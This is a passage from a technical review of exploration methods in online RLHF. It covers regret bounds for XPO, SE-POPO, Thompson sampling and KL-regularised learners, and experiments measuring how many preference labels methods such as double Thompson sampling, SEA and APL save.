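$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; (V_{\max} + R_{\max})\, e^{2R_{\max}} \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\, \log(|\Pi|\,T/\delta)\, \log^2 T}{T}},$$

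where $\lesssim$ means "at most a constant times". $R_{\max}$ is the range of the true reward, and $V_{\max}$ is the largest implicit reward, positive or negative, that any policy in the class can give a response. $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training can choose from. Because of the square root, halving the shortfall takes about four times as many labels.

The remaining factor, $C_{\text{cov}}$, is the coverability of the policy class. For a single prompt it is

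$$C_{\text{cov}} = \min_{\mu}\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi,\; y}\; \frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}.$$

Coverability compares every policy in the class with one fixed distribution $\mu$ over responses. For a given $\mu$, we find the largest ratio of any policy's probability of a response to that response's probability under $\mu$. Coverability is the smallest that this largest ratio can be over all choices of $\mu$. With two responses, giving each a probability of 1/2 under $\mu$ keeps the ratio at or below 2.

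Earlier guarantees in effect used the reference model as $\mu$. In the example, this choice gives a factor of up to 518 when $\beta = 0.02$ and up to 268,000 when $\beta = 0.01$. XPO's guarantee doesn't depend on how rarely the reference model writes the good response, which is its main advantage over passive exploration.

For real text, the only general upper bound on the coverability $C_{\text{cov}}$ is the number of possible responses. Coverability can be far smaller if the policies in the class resemble one another, but it is hard to calculate for an actual language model. This makes it hard to set the bonus strength $\alpha$ as the theorem requires, because $\alpha$ depends on $C_{\text{cov}}$ and $R_{\max}$. The guarantee also applies to the best of the policies produced during training, and identifying that policy requires validation data.

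### Duels that the same response always wins

The factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$ multiplies the error, so the number of labels needed grows as $e^{4R_{\max}}$. Each extra unit of reward range multiplies that number by about 55. At a range of 5, where the best response beats the worst 99.3% of the time, $e^{4R_{\max}}$ is already about 485 million.

Chen and colleagues trace it to the shape of the logistic function. A learner observes wins and losses, estimates the probability of a win, and converts that estimate into a reward gap. The conversion divides the error in the probability by the slope of the logistic function. At a gap of 0 the slope is 0.25, so an error of one percentage point in the probability becomes an error of 0.04 in the gap. At a gap of 5 the slope is 0.0066, and the same error becomes 1.5. The stronger response wins nearly every duel whether the gap is 5 or 6, so telling those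 two gaps apart takes roughly 50 times as many labels as telling 0 from 1.

Xie and colleagues described the exponential factor as intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model, but Chen and colleagues proved that SE-POPO avoids it. Within a stage, the algorithm only has to win against its current opponent as often as the best policy would, which requires no conversion from probabilities to rewards. If the opponent is weak, the stage produces a policy whose reward is higher by a constant amount, and this policy becomes the opponent in the next stage. After about $R_{\max}$ stages, the opponent is good enough that the comparisons are close, so a small loss in win probability means a small loss in reward.

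The number of labels then grows as $R_{\max}^7$. This growth is steep, since doubling the range multiplies the bound by 128, but for a range of 5 this factor is about 78,000, compared with 485 million. (Both bounds have other factors, so only their growth can be compared.) In the main proof, Chen and colleagues assume that the probability of a win is a linear function of known features. This fits poorly with the Bradley-Terry model, where the probability is a curved function of the rewards, although they report an extension to more general classes.

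Li and Yan show that the way the earlier algorithms choose pairs is itself a weakness, not just a source of loose proofs. They prove lower bounds for the two examples from the previous section. In the first, where VPO keeps comparing two poor responses, its shortfall stays above 1/2 for $\frac{1}{2}e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$ rounds with probability at least 16%, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward the learner considers possible. With $r_{\max} = 1$ and $\beta = 0.02$, that is more than $10^{21}$ rounds. The reference model writes the good response a third of the time, so a learner that only sampled from the reference model would soon see it. Optimism with badly chosen pairs is therefore worse than no optimism in this example.

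In the second example, with rewards of 10 and 8 for the two better responses, XPO's scheme can fail to tell them apart for about 11,000 rounds if the reference model writes them rarely enough. The proven loss is only 0.01, with probability at least 1/64. But in the proof the learner splits its output evenly between the two responses, which gives a loss of nearly 1 when $\beta$ is small.

Li and Yan prove that the regret of their own scheme, which compares responses from successive policies, grows as $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, with no exponential factors. With $\beta = 0.02$ the exponent is 0.505, so regret grows nearly as $\sqrt{T}$. A reference model that poorly matches human preferences also does little harm. If it understates the relative frequency of better responses by a factor of up to $\kappa$, the bound grows only as $\kappa^\beta$, which is 1.3 when $\kappa$ is one million.

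However, the proof covers only a fixed list of $A$ responses with no prompts, and the bound contains a term proportional to $A^2\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. With 100 responses, this term exceeds $T$ until $T$ reaches about 100 million. The result is useful for choosing between sampling schemes but not for predicting how many labels a language model needs.

### Guarantees for Thompson sampling

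Wu and Liu's bound for double Thompson sampling covers a fixed list of options. Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, extend the analysis to learners that generalise. In each round, their algorithm draws one plausible value function from the posterior, finds the best policy under that function, and compares a response from that policy with one from the previous round's policy. The previous policy also came from a posterior draw, so the method is close to double Thompson sampling with a slightly outdated second draw.

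They prove that regret is at most of order

$$H\,\kappa\sqrt{d\,T\,\log N}.$$

$H$ is the number of steps in a response. Each step has a reward between 0 and 1, so the total reward is at most $H$. $N$ measures the size of the class of value functions. The dimension $d$ measures how often a learner whose estimates fit all the earlier data can still mispredict new data. For linear functions, $d$ is roughly the number of features.

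$\kappa$ still contains the exponential factor. Feng and Fu define $\kappa$ (unrelated to Li and Yan's) so that the slope of the function that turns reward gaps into preferences never falls below $1/\kappa$. They say $\kappa$ is 2 for the Bradley-Terry model, but it must be at least 4, because the slope of the logistic function is at most 1/4. By their definition, $\kappa$ is about 5 when $H = 1$, 150 when $H = 5$ and 22,000 when $H = 10$. Thompson sampling therefore has the same difficulty with lopsided duels, at least in this proof.

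The guarantee also requires exact draws from the posterior and a class of functions that includes every average the posterior could produce. Feng and Fu acknowledge that adding these averages to a finite class may make it so rich that the regret bound grows in proportion to $T$ and therefore guarantees nothing.

Feel-good Thompson sampling is a variant that adds optimism by giving extra weight to reward functions under which some response would be very good. A duel reveals only differences in reward, so the natural measure of a response is how far its reward exceeds its opponent's. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, trace the optimistic losses of VPO and XPO to this idea. Those methods look for the single reward function that best combines fit and optimism, whereas feel-good Thompson sampling draws one at random.

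### Why a KL penalty makes mistakes cheaper

Most of the guarantees so far have regret growing at about $\sqrt{T}$. Zhao and colleagues prove that with a fixed KL penalty it can grow as $\log T$. The reason follows from the formula for the optimal policy, which implies that the shortfall of any policy $\pi$ is exactly

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

If the learner's estimated rewards contain errors $e(y)$ that are small compared with $\beta$, and it uses the policy that is optimal for those estimates, this is approximately

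$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi^*}[e(y)]}{2\beta}.$$

The shortfall therefore depends on the square of the error. With a penalty, a small error shifts the probabilities only a little, whereas a learner without one always writes the response that looks best, so the same error can make it switch entirely to the wrong one.

After $t$ labels, a typical error is proportional to $1/\sqrt{t}$. Over $T$ rounds, the sum of errors of that size grows as $\sqrt{T}$, while the sum of their squares grows as $\log T$. For 10,000 rounds, the sums are about 200 and 10. Earlier analyses ignored the KL term at this step and summed the errors rather than their squares.

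Zhao and colleagues' algorithm, KL-UCB, still uses optimism, adding a bonus to the estimated reward and sampling from the policy that is optimal for the total. Its regret is proportional to $1/\beta$ and to the logarithm of $T$. However, the learner observes a numerical reward for each response, so the proof does not have to deal with rewards inferred from duels. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty helps explain why chatbots improve so much with only tens of thousands of examples. A reference model that already writes good responses fairly often would explain this equally well.

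### Greedy sampling without a bonus

The bonus isn't necessary for logarithmic growth. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, analyse a learner that fits a reward function to the labels, takes the optimal policy for that function, and compares a response from that policy with one from the reference model. The learner is greedy in that it uses the reward estimate without adding a bonus. It still samples its responses at random, so its exploration is essentially passive.

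They prove that regret is at most of order $e^{1/\beta}\, d \log(N T)$, where $N is now the number of candidate reward functions. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy for any reward function gives each response between $e^{-1/\beta}$ and $e^{1/\beta}$ times its probability under the reference model. The reference model therefore gives some probability to every response that a good policy would write. Every comparison includes a fresh draw from the reference model, so errors in the estimated rewards of those responses eventually show up in the labels. KL-UCB's proof instead uses the bonus to keep the estimates above the true rewards, so it only needs to control the errors at the responses the learner writes.

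The same result holds without the Bradley-Terry model, for judges whose preferences may be cyclic. The target is then a policy that no other policy can beat once the KL penalties are included. The best earlier bound for that setting grew as $\sqrt{T}$.

However, this regret counts only the learned policy's response. If both responses counted, as they would with real users, regret would normally grow in proportion to $T$, because the reference model never improves.

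Wu and colleagues also simulated greedy and optimistic learners with six fixed responses. The two learners' regret curves were very similar, with slightly higher regret for the greedy learner. But the simulation used $\beta = 1$, where $e^{1/\beta}$ is only about 2.7, so it doesn't test the values of $\beta$ at which exploration should matter.

### The size of β and the coverage of the reference model

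The lower bound for online DPO and the guarantee for greedy sampling both contain an exponential in $1/\beta$, so they don't contradict each other. In *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, Wu and colleagues analyse an optimistic learner that receives preference labels and compares responses from successive policies. For rewards between 0 and 1, they prove logarithmic regret with $1/\beta$ in place of the exponential.

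| β | Rounds for which online DPO can fail | Factor in greedy sampling's bound | Factor in the optimistic learner's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no result | 2.7 | 1 |
| 0.1 | no result | 22,000 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 5 × 10⁸ | 20 |
| 0.02 | 260 | 5 × 10²¹ | 50 |
| 0.01 | 134,000 | 3 × 10⁴³ | 100 |

The last two columns are multipliers in upper bounds, not numbers of rounds, and actual regret may be much lower. With $\beta = 1$, there is almost nothing for optimism to improve. With $\beta = 0.02$, greedy sampling has no useful guarantee, but optimism might.

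A strong penalty makes rare good responses matter less, but it doesn't help the learner find them. Suppose the reference model writes an excellent response once in a million attempts and rewards lie between 0 and 1. With $\beta = 1$, even the best policy under the penalty would write it at most 2.7 times in a million. A learner that never discovers the response therefore has almost no added regret under the penalty, though its users would never see it. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, warn that an algorithm with logarithmic regret under the penalty may not have the lowest possible regret without it.

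They also find where regret switches from one growth rate to the other, for $K$ fixed options with observed rewards. Ignoring logarithms, KL-UCB's regret is about $K/\beta$ if $\beta$ is above $\sqrt{K/T}$, and about $\sqrt{KT}$ if it is below. They prove nearly matching lower bounds for both cases. With 100 options and $\beta = 0.02$, the penalty makes the problem easier only after about 250,000 rounds.

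The same is true for a single pair of equally good responses. After $n$ labels, the standard error of the estimated reward gap is about $2/\sqrt{n}$. Because of the penalty, errors in the gap do little harm once they are smaller than $\beta$. Reducing the standard error to $\beta$ takes about 4 labels when $\beta = 1$, but 10,000 when $\beta = 0.02$.

The difficulty of passive exploration also depends on how often the reference model writes good responses. If it writes one 10% of the time, passive exploration will find one within about ten draws, however small $\beta$ is. The exponential factors describe the worst reference model that a given $\beta$ allows. So deliberate exploration has a provable advantage when there are good responses that the reference model almost never writes and the penalty is weak enough that the best policy would write them. This is consistent with the larger gain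 from exploration bonuses on mathematics problems that the base model had failed to solve in two attempts.

Wu and colleagues' second sampling method, in the f-divergence paper, explores deliberately without measuring uncertainty. It favors responses whose probability would change most if their estimated reward changed slightly. Under the ordinary KL penalty, that change is proportional to the response's current probability, so the rule samples from the current policy. The method chooses both responses this way in a little less than half of the rounds. In the others, it compares a response from a version of the policy tilted toward high estimated rewards with one from a version tilted toward low ones.

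They prove that its shortfall eventually shrinks as $1/T$, faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$. But the proof applies only in the limit of many labels, when the estimate is already close to the truth, so it does not bound how long a rare response might remain undiscovered. In simulations with ten fixed responses, this method did better than the optimistic one, and greedy sampling was again competitive.

### What the proofs assume

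XPO's guarantee requires finding the exact minimum of a non-convex loss after every label. Xie and colleagues expect this to become harder as $\beta$ shrinks, which is also when exploration is most valuable in theory. In practice, developers take a limited number of gradient steps after each batch, which may not reach that minimum.

The proofs also assume that the class of reward functions or policies contains the true one, so a learner can rule out wrong candidates until only good ones remain. If the class doesn't contain the true one, more labels may make the learner confident in a wrong answer, and a bonus based on disagreement within the class won't reveal the error. Most of the proofs assume that judges follow the Bradley-Terry model with a single, fixed reward function. Annotators who disagree with one another, or who prefer longer answers, can violate this assumption.

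Even if all these assumptions held, the bounds would be too loose to predict label counts. XPO's bound includes the logarithm of the number of policies in the class, which is about 90 billion if we count every possible setting of a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights. With 60,000 labels, the square root in the bound is then above 1,000 even if every other factor is 1, while rewards typically differ by a few units. Counting every setting of the weights is crude, and a better measure of complexity might be far smaller, but nobody can calculate from these theorems how many labels exploration would save on a real model.

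## How many labels did posterior sampling save in the first language-model experiments?

Two studies from 2024 were the first to test posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, thoroughly on language models. Dwaracherla and colleagues kept the language model fixed and reported a tenfold saving in labels. Liu and colleagues trained the language model as the labels came in and reported a two- to fivefold saving. Asghari and colleagues and Melikidze and colleagues ran larger experiments in 2026.

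### A fixed language model and a simulated judge

Dwaracherla and colleagues took their prompts, which were requests for help, from a public dataset compiled by the AI company Anthropic. Gemini Nano, a small Google model, wrote 100 candidate responses to each prompt. The judge was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro and trained on human preferences. Its choices matched the human choices on about 75% of the human-labelled pairs held out from training. They made the judge larger than the learner because human preferences are probably more complex than anything the learner can represent.

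The judge was also noisy. It scored both responses, converted the difference into a probability with the Bradley-Terry model, and drew the label at random using that probability. Two labels for the same pair agreed only about 62% of the time on average. Agreement would be roughly this high if the judge chose one response 75% of the time, since $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.625$. A 75% probability corresponds to a reward gap of 1.1. Dwaracherla and colleagues think of this noise mainly as disagreement between people, so the learner has to find what a pool of raters prefers on average.

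The experiments trained only the reward model. Its ten heads were small networks that took fixed features from Gemini Nano's last layer as input. After each round of 32 labels, the heads trained on random batches from the latest 3,200 labels.

The researchers measured progress on 2,048 new prompts. For each prompt, Gemini Nano generated 100 responses, and the judge compared the one the reward model scored highest with a single ordinary response from Gemini Nano. The win rate is the judge's average probability of preferring the highest-scoring response. Picking the best of 100 substitutes for training the policy. With more candidates, the reward model can move the answers further from Gemini Nano's usual output, much as a weaker KL penalty would.

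### Boltzmann exploration

Double Thompson sampling differs from passive exploration in two ways, because it uses the estimated rewards and also their uncertainty. To separate these effects, Dwaracherla and colleagues included Boltzmann exploration, which uses a single reward model without any measure of uncertainty. It draws two different responses at random from the candidates, and the chance of drawing a candidate is proportional to

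$$e^{\,r(x,y)/\tau}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the rule favours high scores. Suppose a single reward model gave the four responses in the earlier example their average scores of 2.0 for A, 1.8 for B, 0.1 for C and −1.0 for D. With $\tau = 10$, the rule would compare A with B 22% of the time, slightly more than the 17% for a purely random choice. With $\tau = 1$ it would do so 74% of the time, and with $\tau = 0.1$ almost always.

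Among temperatures up to 1,000, low ones worked best and very high ones did about as well as passive exploration. So it helps to compare responses that the reward model already rates highly. A variant that always took the top-scoring response first and drew only the second at random did no better.

Double Thompson sampling clearly beat Boltzmann exploration, the best rule tested that didn't use uncertainty. The advantage probably doesn't come from averaging ten heads instead of using one, since the ensemble was no better than a single reward model at predicting individual labels.

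### The tenfold saving

Averaged over five runs, double Thompson sampling ended with the highest win rate. With about a tenth as many labels, it matched the win rate that passive exploration reached after 30,000, which took roughly 94 rounds of labelling instead of 938.

This ratio depends heavily on how flat the passive curve is. If the win rate rises by one percentage point each time the number of labels doubles, a rule that is 3.3 points ahead saves a factor of about ten. If each doubling added three points, the same lead would save a factor of only about two. All the curves in this experiment flattened out, so a moderate lead in quality could appear as a very large saving in labels.

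The limit of 3,200 stored labels may have made the passive curve flatter. When double Thompson sampling had used 3,000 labels, it was still training on all of them. After 30,000 labels, the passive learner had dropped the oldest 89% from its training data. Those labels had already shaped its weights, but it could no longer go back to them. A passive learner that trained on everything it had collected might have improved further, and the saving would then have been smaller. (Double Thompson sampling had the same limit, so it might also have ended higher.)

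Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute the flattening to the reward model's limited capacity, but in a separate test they made the hidden layers of the single reward model up to 16 times wider and saw no substantial improvement. The fixed features from Gemini Nano may have been the greater limit, and the authors expect training those features too would help.

They also observed that the saving grew with the number of labels, and suggest it could reach several orders of magnitude with billions of interactions, which is a long extrapolation from tens of thousands of labels. If passive exploration levels off below double Thompson sampling, the ratio of passive labels to double Thompson sampling labels needed for the same performance eventually becomes infinite, because no number of passive labels would be enough. The ratio then reflects where the two methods level off and is of little use for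 measuring the value of a label.

Asghari and colleagues, who include three of this study's four authors, later summarised the earlier literature as reporting twofold to fivefold gains. They cite the 2024 experiment as part of that literature but don't explain why their figure is lower than ten.

### Why infomax fell behind

Infomax did very well in the early rounds but later fell far short of double Thompson sampling. Early on, the reward model has learned from so few labels that almost any informative label improves it. Later, progress depends on ordering the best few candidates correctly, and Dwaracherla and colleagues suspect that infomax kept choosing comparisons whose labels were informative but didn't help to find those candidates.

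The experiments measured performance in a way that suits double Thompson sampling well. The win rate depends on which of 100 candidates the reward model ranks first, and double Thompson sampling sends the judge candidates that at least one head ranks first. Passive pairs rarely include such responses, since two candidates chosen at random from 100 are both among the ten best less than 1% of the time. The tenfold advantage could therefore be smaller if the final answers came from a trained policy.

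### Checking the uncertainty estimates

Dwaracherla and colleagues tested the ensemble's predictions of several labels at once using log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to what happened. Lower is better. Their version comes from *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2022), which explains the idea with a bag of coins.

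Suppose the bag holds 1,000 coins, each with its own unknown bias, and every chance of heads from 0 to 1 is equally likely. A forecaster who believes every coin is fair correctly predicts a 50% chance of heads for a single toss, so only repeated tosses of the same coin can reveal the mistake.

If we toss ten coins chosen at random from the bag, there is a 96% chance that we toss no coin twice. If we instead toss a single coin ten times, a forecaster who thinks that all 1,000 coins share one unknown bias would get a perfect score, despite drawing false conclusions about the other 999. Osband and colleagues therefore pick two coins at random and toss only those two.

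For example, suppose the first coin gives five heads in a row and the second gives five tails in a row:

| Belief about the coins | Probability of these ten results | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| Each has its own unknown bias (correct) | 1 in 36 | 3.6 |
| Every coin is fair | 1 in 1,024 | 6.9 |
| All share one unknown bias | 1 in 2,772 | 7.9 |

With preference labels, each coin is a prompt with two responses, and each toss is a label. The test draws two such comparisons at random, builds a longer list by drawing repeatedly from the two, and calculates the log-loss for all the labels on the list together. It then averages over many lists. Osband and colleagues found that this measure predicted how well different models performed at making decisions in simulated bandit problems, while log-loss on single predictions hardly distinguished the models.

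The ensemble clearly beat the single reward model on this measure. Its loss should have been higher if its heads had disagreed at random, so their disagreement carries information. But the single model is easy to beat because it represents no epistemic uncertainty. Dwaracherla and colleagues call the result a sanity check, which seems right. The result doesn't show that ten heads come close to the true posterior.

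### One prompt in detail

To illustrate how uncertainty helps, Dwaracherla and colleagues followed one test-set prompt on which double Thompson sampling and Boltzmann exploration ended up favouring different responses. The judge picks the response favoured by double Thompson sampling 57.5% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.3.

At some points during training, the ensemble's average prediction for this pair was below 50%, so it ranked the two responses in the wrong order. But the heads disagreed enough that a range of two standard deviations around the average still extended above 50%. After 40,000 labels the average had risen above 50%, but the single reward model trained with Boltzmann exploration still ranked the responses in the wrong order.

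The paper's explanation is that double Thompson sampling went on to resolve its uncertainty, while Boltzmann exploration could not detect its error. That is plausible, but the two responses belong to the test set, so the learner never received a label on them. The correction must have come from labels on other prompts, which changed the scores here through shared features. A single prompt can't show how often such corrections happen.

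### SEA trains the policy as well

In SEA, the language model learns along with the reward model. Liu and colleagues tested it on summarising Reddit posts, using three models from Pythia, an open family of language models. The models had 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and had already learned to imitate good summaries.

The main judge was an open reward model with 8 billion parameters. It always chose the summary it scored higher, so its labels contained no noise, unlike the Gemini simulator's. The budget was 50,000 labels, and every experiment ran three times.

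The policy generated 20 candidates per prompt, and an ensemble of 20 heads chose the pair to compare by SEA's rule for paid annotators. The judge labelled every pair for the first 1,000 labels, so that the heads had some training before they started to influence the policy. After that, the judge labelled each pair with probability 0.7, and otherwise a randomly drawn head supplied a pseudo-label. The policy trained on both kinds of label in batches of 128 pairs, while the heads trained on batches drawn from all the judge's labels so far.

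Ji and colleagues replace the judge's labels with pseudo-labels only when the model is confident, whereas SEA uses pseudo-labels at random, even for pairs on which the heads disagree. Suppose that 14 of the 20 heads score one response higher and that each head labels according to its own scores. The pseudo-labels then favour that response 70% of the time. This should keep the policy writing both kinds of response until the judge's labels show which kind is better. Liu and colleagues compare the method to Dyna, a 1990 design in which a learner also trains on experience simulated by its own model of the world.

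Pseudo-labels make it harder to tell where a saving comes from. For every 70 labels from the judge, the policy also trains on about 30 pseudo-labeled pairs, so it gets about 43% more training pairs than a passive learner with the same number of judge labels.

### Three training losses

To check that the results didn't depend on DPO, Liu and colleagues also trained policies with two other losses, known as IPO and SLiC. All three depend on how far training has separated the winner from the loser:

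$$h = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}.$$

| Loss | Formula | Effect on $h$ |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$ | pushes it up without limit, but ever more weakly |
| IPO | $\big(h - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$ | pulls it toward a fixed target |
| SLiC | $\max(0,\, 1-\beta h)$ | pushes it up steadily until it reaches $1/\beta$ |

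For SLiC they used $\beta = 0.2$, so training stops separating the two responses once $h$ reaches 5.

SEA had a higher win rate than both offline training and passive online training at all three model sizes and with all three loss functions. It matched the win rates of passive online training with between a fifth and a half as many labels. Passive online training is a demanding baseline because it beat offline training in every setting.

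The choice of loss mattered once the pairs were well chosen. With the 1-billion-parameter model, offline training ended at a win rate of about 70% with DPO, IPO and SLiC alike, but SEA improved much more with DPO than with the other two. This is possibly because IPO and SLiC limit how far any one pair can separate its two responses, and so limit how much the model can learn from a very informative pair.

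### Two earlier methods on larger models

Liu and colleagues also tested two earlier methods in the same online system. One was XPO, which adds an exploration bonus to the DPO loss. The other was active preference learning (APL), which Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*.

APL needs no ensemble. It calculates the implicit reward of both responses in each available pair and requests labels for the pairs whose rewards differ most. An optional first step keeps only the prompts on which the policy's responses vary most, as measured by entropy. This is nearly the opposite of Ji and colleagues' rule, which requests a label only when the difference in reward is small. Muldrew and colleagues argue that confident predictions are worth testing because DPO makes a large correction when one is wrong.

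The experiments tested APL on two models with about 800 million parameters, with GPT-4 as the judge and nine runs of each experiment. On positive film reviews, APL without the entropy step had a win rate of 82% after 256 labels, compared with 76% for random selection. The difference fell to two points after 768 labels. On summaries, APL reached 58% with 384 labels, while random selection reached only 56% with 512. APL therefore saved at least a quarter of the labels, although random selection had gained only one point between 256 and 512 labels.

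The argument about large corrections is weaker than it sounds. DPO scales each update by the probability that the policy gave to the outcome that didn't happen. If the policy gives a response a 95% chance of winning, the factor is 0.95 when that response loses and 0.05 when it wins. If the policy gives each response a 50% chance, the factor is always 0.5. Confident predictions therefore have a larger average factor only if they are wrong more than half the time. APL's benefit must come from something else. For example, a few very large corrections may be especially valuable, or the two responses in the pairs APL selects may differ more.

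In Liu and colleagues' experiments, APL needed far fewer labels than passive online training with the 1-billion-parameter model. The advantage shrank at 2.8 billion parameters and almost disappeared at 6.9 billion. XPO gave a slightly better final policy only at the smallest size.

For APL, a likely explanation is that larger models rank responses correctly more often, so fewer of the selected pairs lead to a correction. XPO's fading advantage fits the theory of exploration bonuses, which predicts a large benefit only when the starting model almost never writes the best responses. Larger models probably write good summaries often enough without a bonus.

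The two tests of APL also differ in scale and training. Muldrew and colleagues stopped at 512 or 768 labels and retrained the model from its starting point after each batch, while Liu and colleagues continued to 50,000 labels and updated the policy in small steps.

A later experiment suggests that the quality of the starting model matters more than its size. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested APL on four newer models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. It found almost no gain in win rate over random pairs, even with the smallest model, and attributes this to how much such models have already learned before preference training. It didn't test any ensemble-based rule, so its result isn't direct evidence against SEA.

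### Which parts of SEA account for the saving

Liu and colleagues tested the components of SEA by training seven variants of the 1-billion-parameter model with DPO. Some variants answered the test prompts directly with the policy, while others sampled several responses from a model and used the ensemble to pick the best one.

| Variant | Pairs for the judge | Policy training | Answers at test time |
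|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | random | judge's labels | policy |
| 2 | chosen with the ensemble | judge's labels | policy |
| 3 (SEA) | chosen with the ensemble | judge's labels and pseudo-labels | policy |
| 4 | random | judge's labels | best of several |
| 5 | chosen with the ensemble | judge's labels | best of several |
| 6 | chosen with the ensemble | judge's labels and pseudo-labels | best of several |
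| 7 | chosen with the ensemble | none | best of several from the initial model |

Variant 2 did better than variant 1, and variant 3 did better than both. Likewise, variant 5 did better than variant 4, and variant 6 did better than both. So choosing the pairs helped even without pseudo-labels, and adding pseudo-labels helped further. Comparing variants 4 and 5 isolates the effect of choosing the pairs, because both train a policy and an ensemble, both use the ensemble at test time, and they differ only in which pairs the judge labels.

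Variant 7 reproduces the approach of Dwaracherla and colleagues, in which the language model never changes. The variant stopped improving once its reward model had converged, so the fixed language model may be another reason the curves in the earlier study flattened.

The ablation lacks a variant that chooses pairs with a single reward model, as Boltzmann exploration does. The first response in every SEA pair is the candidate that some head scores highest, so it will usually be better than a random candidate. Some of the improvement from variant 1 to variant 2 could come from this higher quality, which a single reward model might also provide. Dwaracherla and colleagues did include Boltzmann exploration in their comparison, so their study is better evidence that the uncertainty estimates themselves help, even though SEA's setting is more realistic.

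### Which selection rule was best

Another experiment compared three ways of using the ensemble to choose pairs. The first was double Thompson sampling. The second was SEA's rule for paid annotators, which mixes Thompson sampling with variance. The third chose the pair whose reward gap varied most across the heads, regardless of quality.

Double Thompson sampling gave the best responses during collection, and the pure uncertainty rule gave the worst. But when Liu and colleagues tested the trained policy on new prompts, SEA's mixed rule had improved it fastest, followed by the pure uncertainty rule and then double Thompson sampling.

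They give two reasons. Double Thompson sampling explores less, and it tends to compare two responses of similar quality, which produces smaller updates to the policy.

This seems to contradict the earlier study, where a rule based only on uncertainty did much worse than double Thompson sampling. But the two experiments used the labels differently. Dwaracherla and colleagues used them only to train a reward model that picked the best of 100 candidates, so labels on top candidates were the most useful. In SEA, the same pairs also train the policy directly, and a pair with a clear difference in quality can teach it more than two good answers of similar quality. The uncertainty rules also differ slightly, since infomax uses the variance of the predicted preference instead of the variance of the reward gap.

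Liu and colleagues describe the earlier study as mismatched because it used a rule designed to produce good responses during collection but measured only the final result. The criticism is fair in theory, but double Thompson sampling gave the best final result of the four rules in that test, and nobody had yet tried the mixed rule there.

### A language model as judge

Most of SEA's results rely on a judge without noise. For a more realistic test, Liu and colleagues replaced it with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which read both summaries and chose one. The win rates fluctuated more, possibly because this judge's choices were partly random.

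SEA again learned fastest and ended with the best policy, but the two earlier methods, APL and XPO, swapped ranks. APL had been clearly better than passive online training at this model size. This time it learned quickly at first, but passive training later overtook it. XPO was unstable early on but finished ahead of passive training. The ranking of the simpler methods therefore depended on the judge, even with the same task and starting model.

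Label noise could explain what happened to APL. APL selects pairs where the policy confidently expects one response to win, and DPO makes its largest changes when the judge picks the other. A large correction is appropriate if the judge is noiseless, because the policy must be wrong, but a noisy judge may have mislabeled the pair. APL's original success came with a consistent judge, GPT-4. Muldrew and colleagues chose it because, in a trial on 50 pairs, it repeated its verdict more than 90% of the time, compared with only about 60% for GPT-3.5.

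## How much of the tenfold saving reported in 2026 comes from modelling uncertainty?

In March 2026, Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that their method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match a policy trained offline on 200,000. Because this tenfold saving is measured against an offline learner, it includes any saving that collecting labels online would give even with random pairs. Liu and colleagues had measured their two- to fivefold saving against a learner that already collected labels online. Choosing pairs by uncertainty probably accounts for a factor of two to five, although that estimate relies partly on other groups' experiments.

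### Four ways to spend the labels

The policy was a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's family of open models. It had been trained to imitate good answers but had no preference training. The 200,000 training prompts came from an internal collection that covers writing, coding, science, reading comprehension and other topics. Each prompt got one label from a noisy simulator trained on human preferences, as in the 2024 experiments by Dwaracherla and colleagues, but this one was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

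The experiment had four arms:

| Arm | Which model writes the responses | Which two go to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | the starting model | a random pair |
| Periodic | a policy retrained after every 25,600 labels | a random pair |
| Plain online | a policy updated after every 64 labels | a random two of 16 |
| Online with infomax | a policy updated after every 64 labels | the two of 16 whose predicted preference varies most across 100 heads |

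The researchers measured progress on 1,000 new prompts. The trained policy and the starting model each answered every prompt, using the most probable next token at each step. The win rate is the simulator's average probability of preferring the trained policy's answer.

The offline arm had some advantage because its policy was saved every 160 steps and the final policy was whichever saved version did best on a separate set of 1,000 prompts. The periodic arm has little bearing on the headline result because at 20,000 labels it was still doing the same thing as the offline arm. The starting model wrote the responses for the periodic arm's first 25,600 labels.

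### The policy update

Unlike in DPO, the labels train only the reward model, and the policy learns from the reward model's predictions. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y$ and $y'$, the online arms move the policy's weights in the direction

$$\Big(p_\phi(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon\Big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The gradient at the end is the direction that raises the probability of $y$ fastest. The bracket sets the size and sign of the step. Every pair enters twice, once in each order. If the reward model gives $y$ an 80% chance of winning, and we ignore $\epsilon$ for now, the update raises the probability of $y$ with weight 0.3 and lowers that of $y'$ with the same weight.

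A second term pulls the policy toward a moving average of its own past weights. Unlike the fixed reference model in the usual KL penalty, this average limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it can eventually go. The proofs about exploration assume a fixed reference model, so they don't apply directly to this method.

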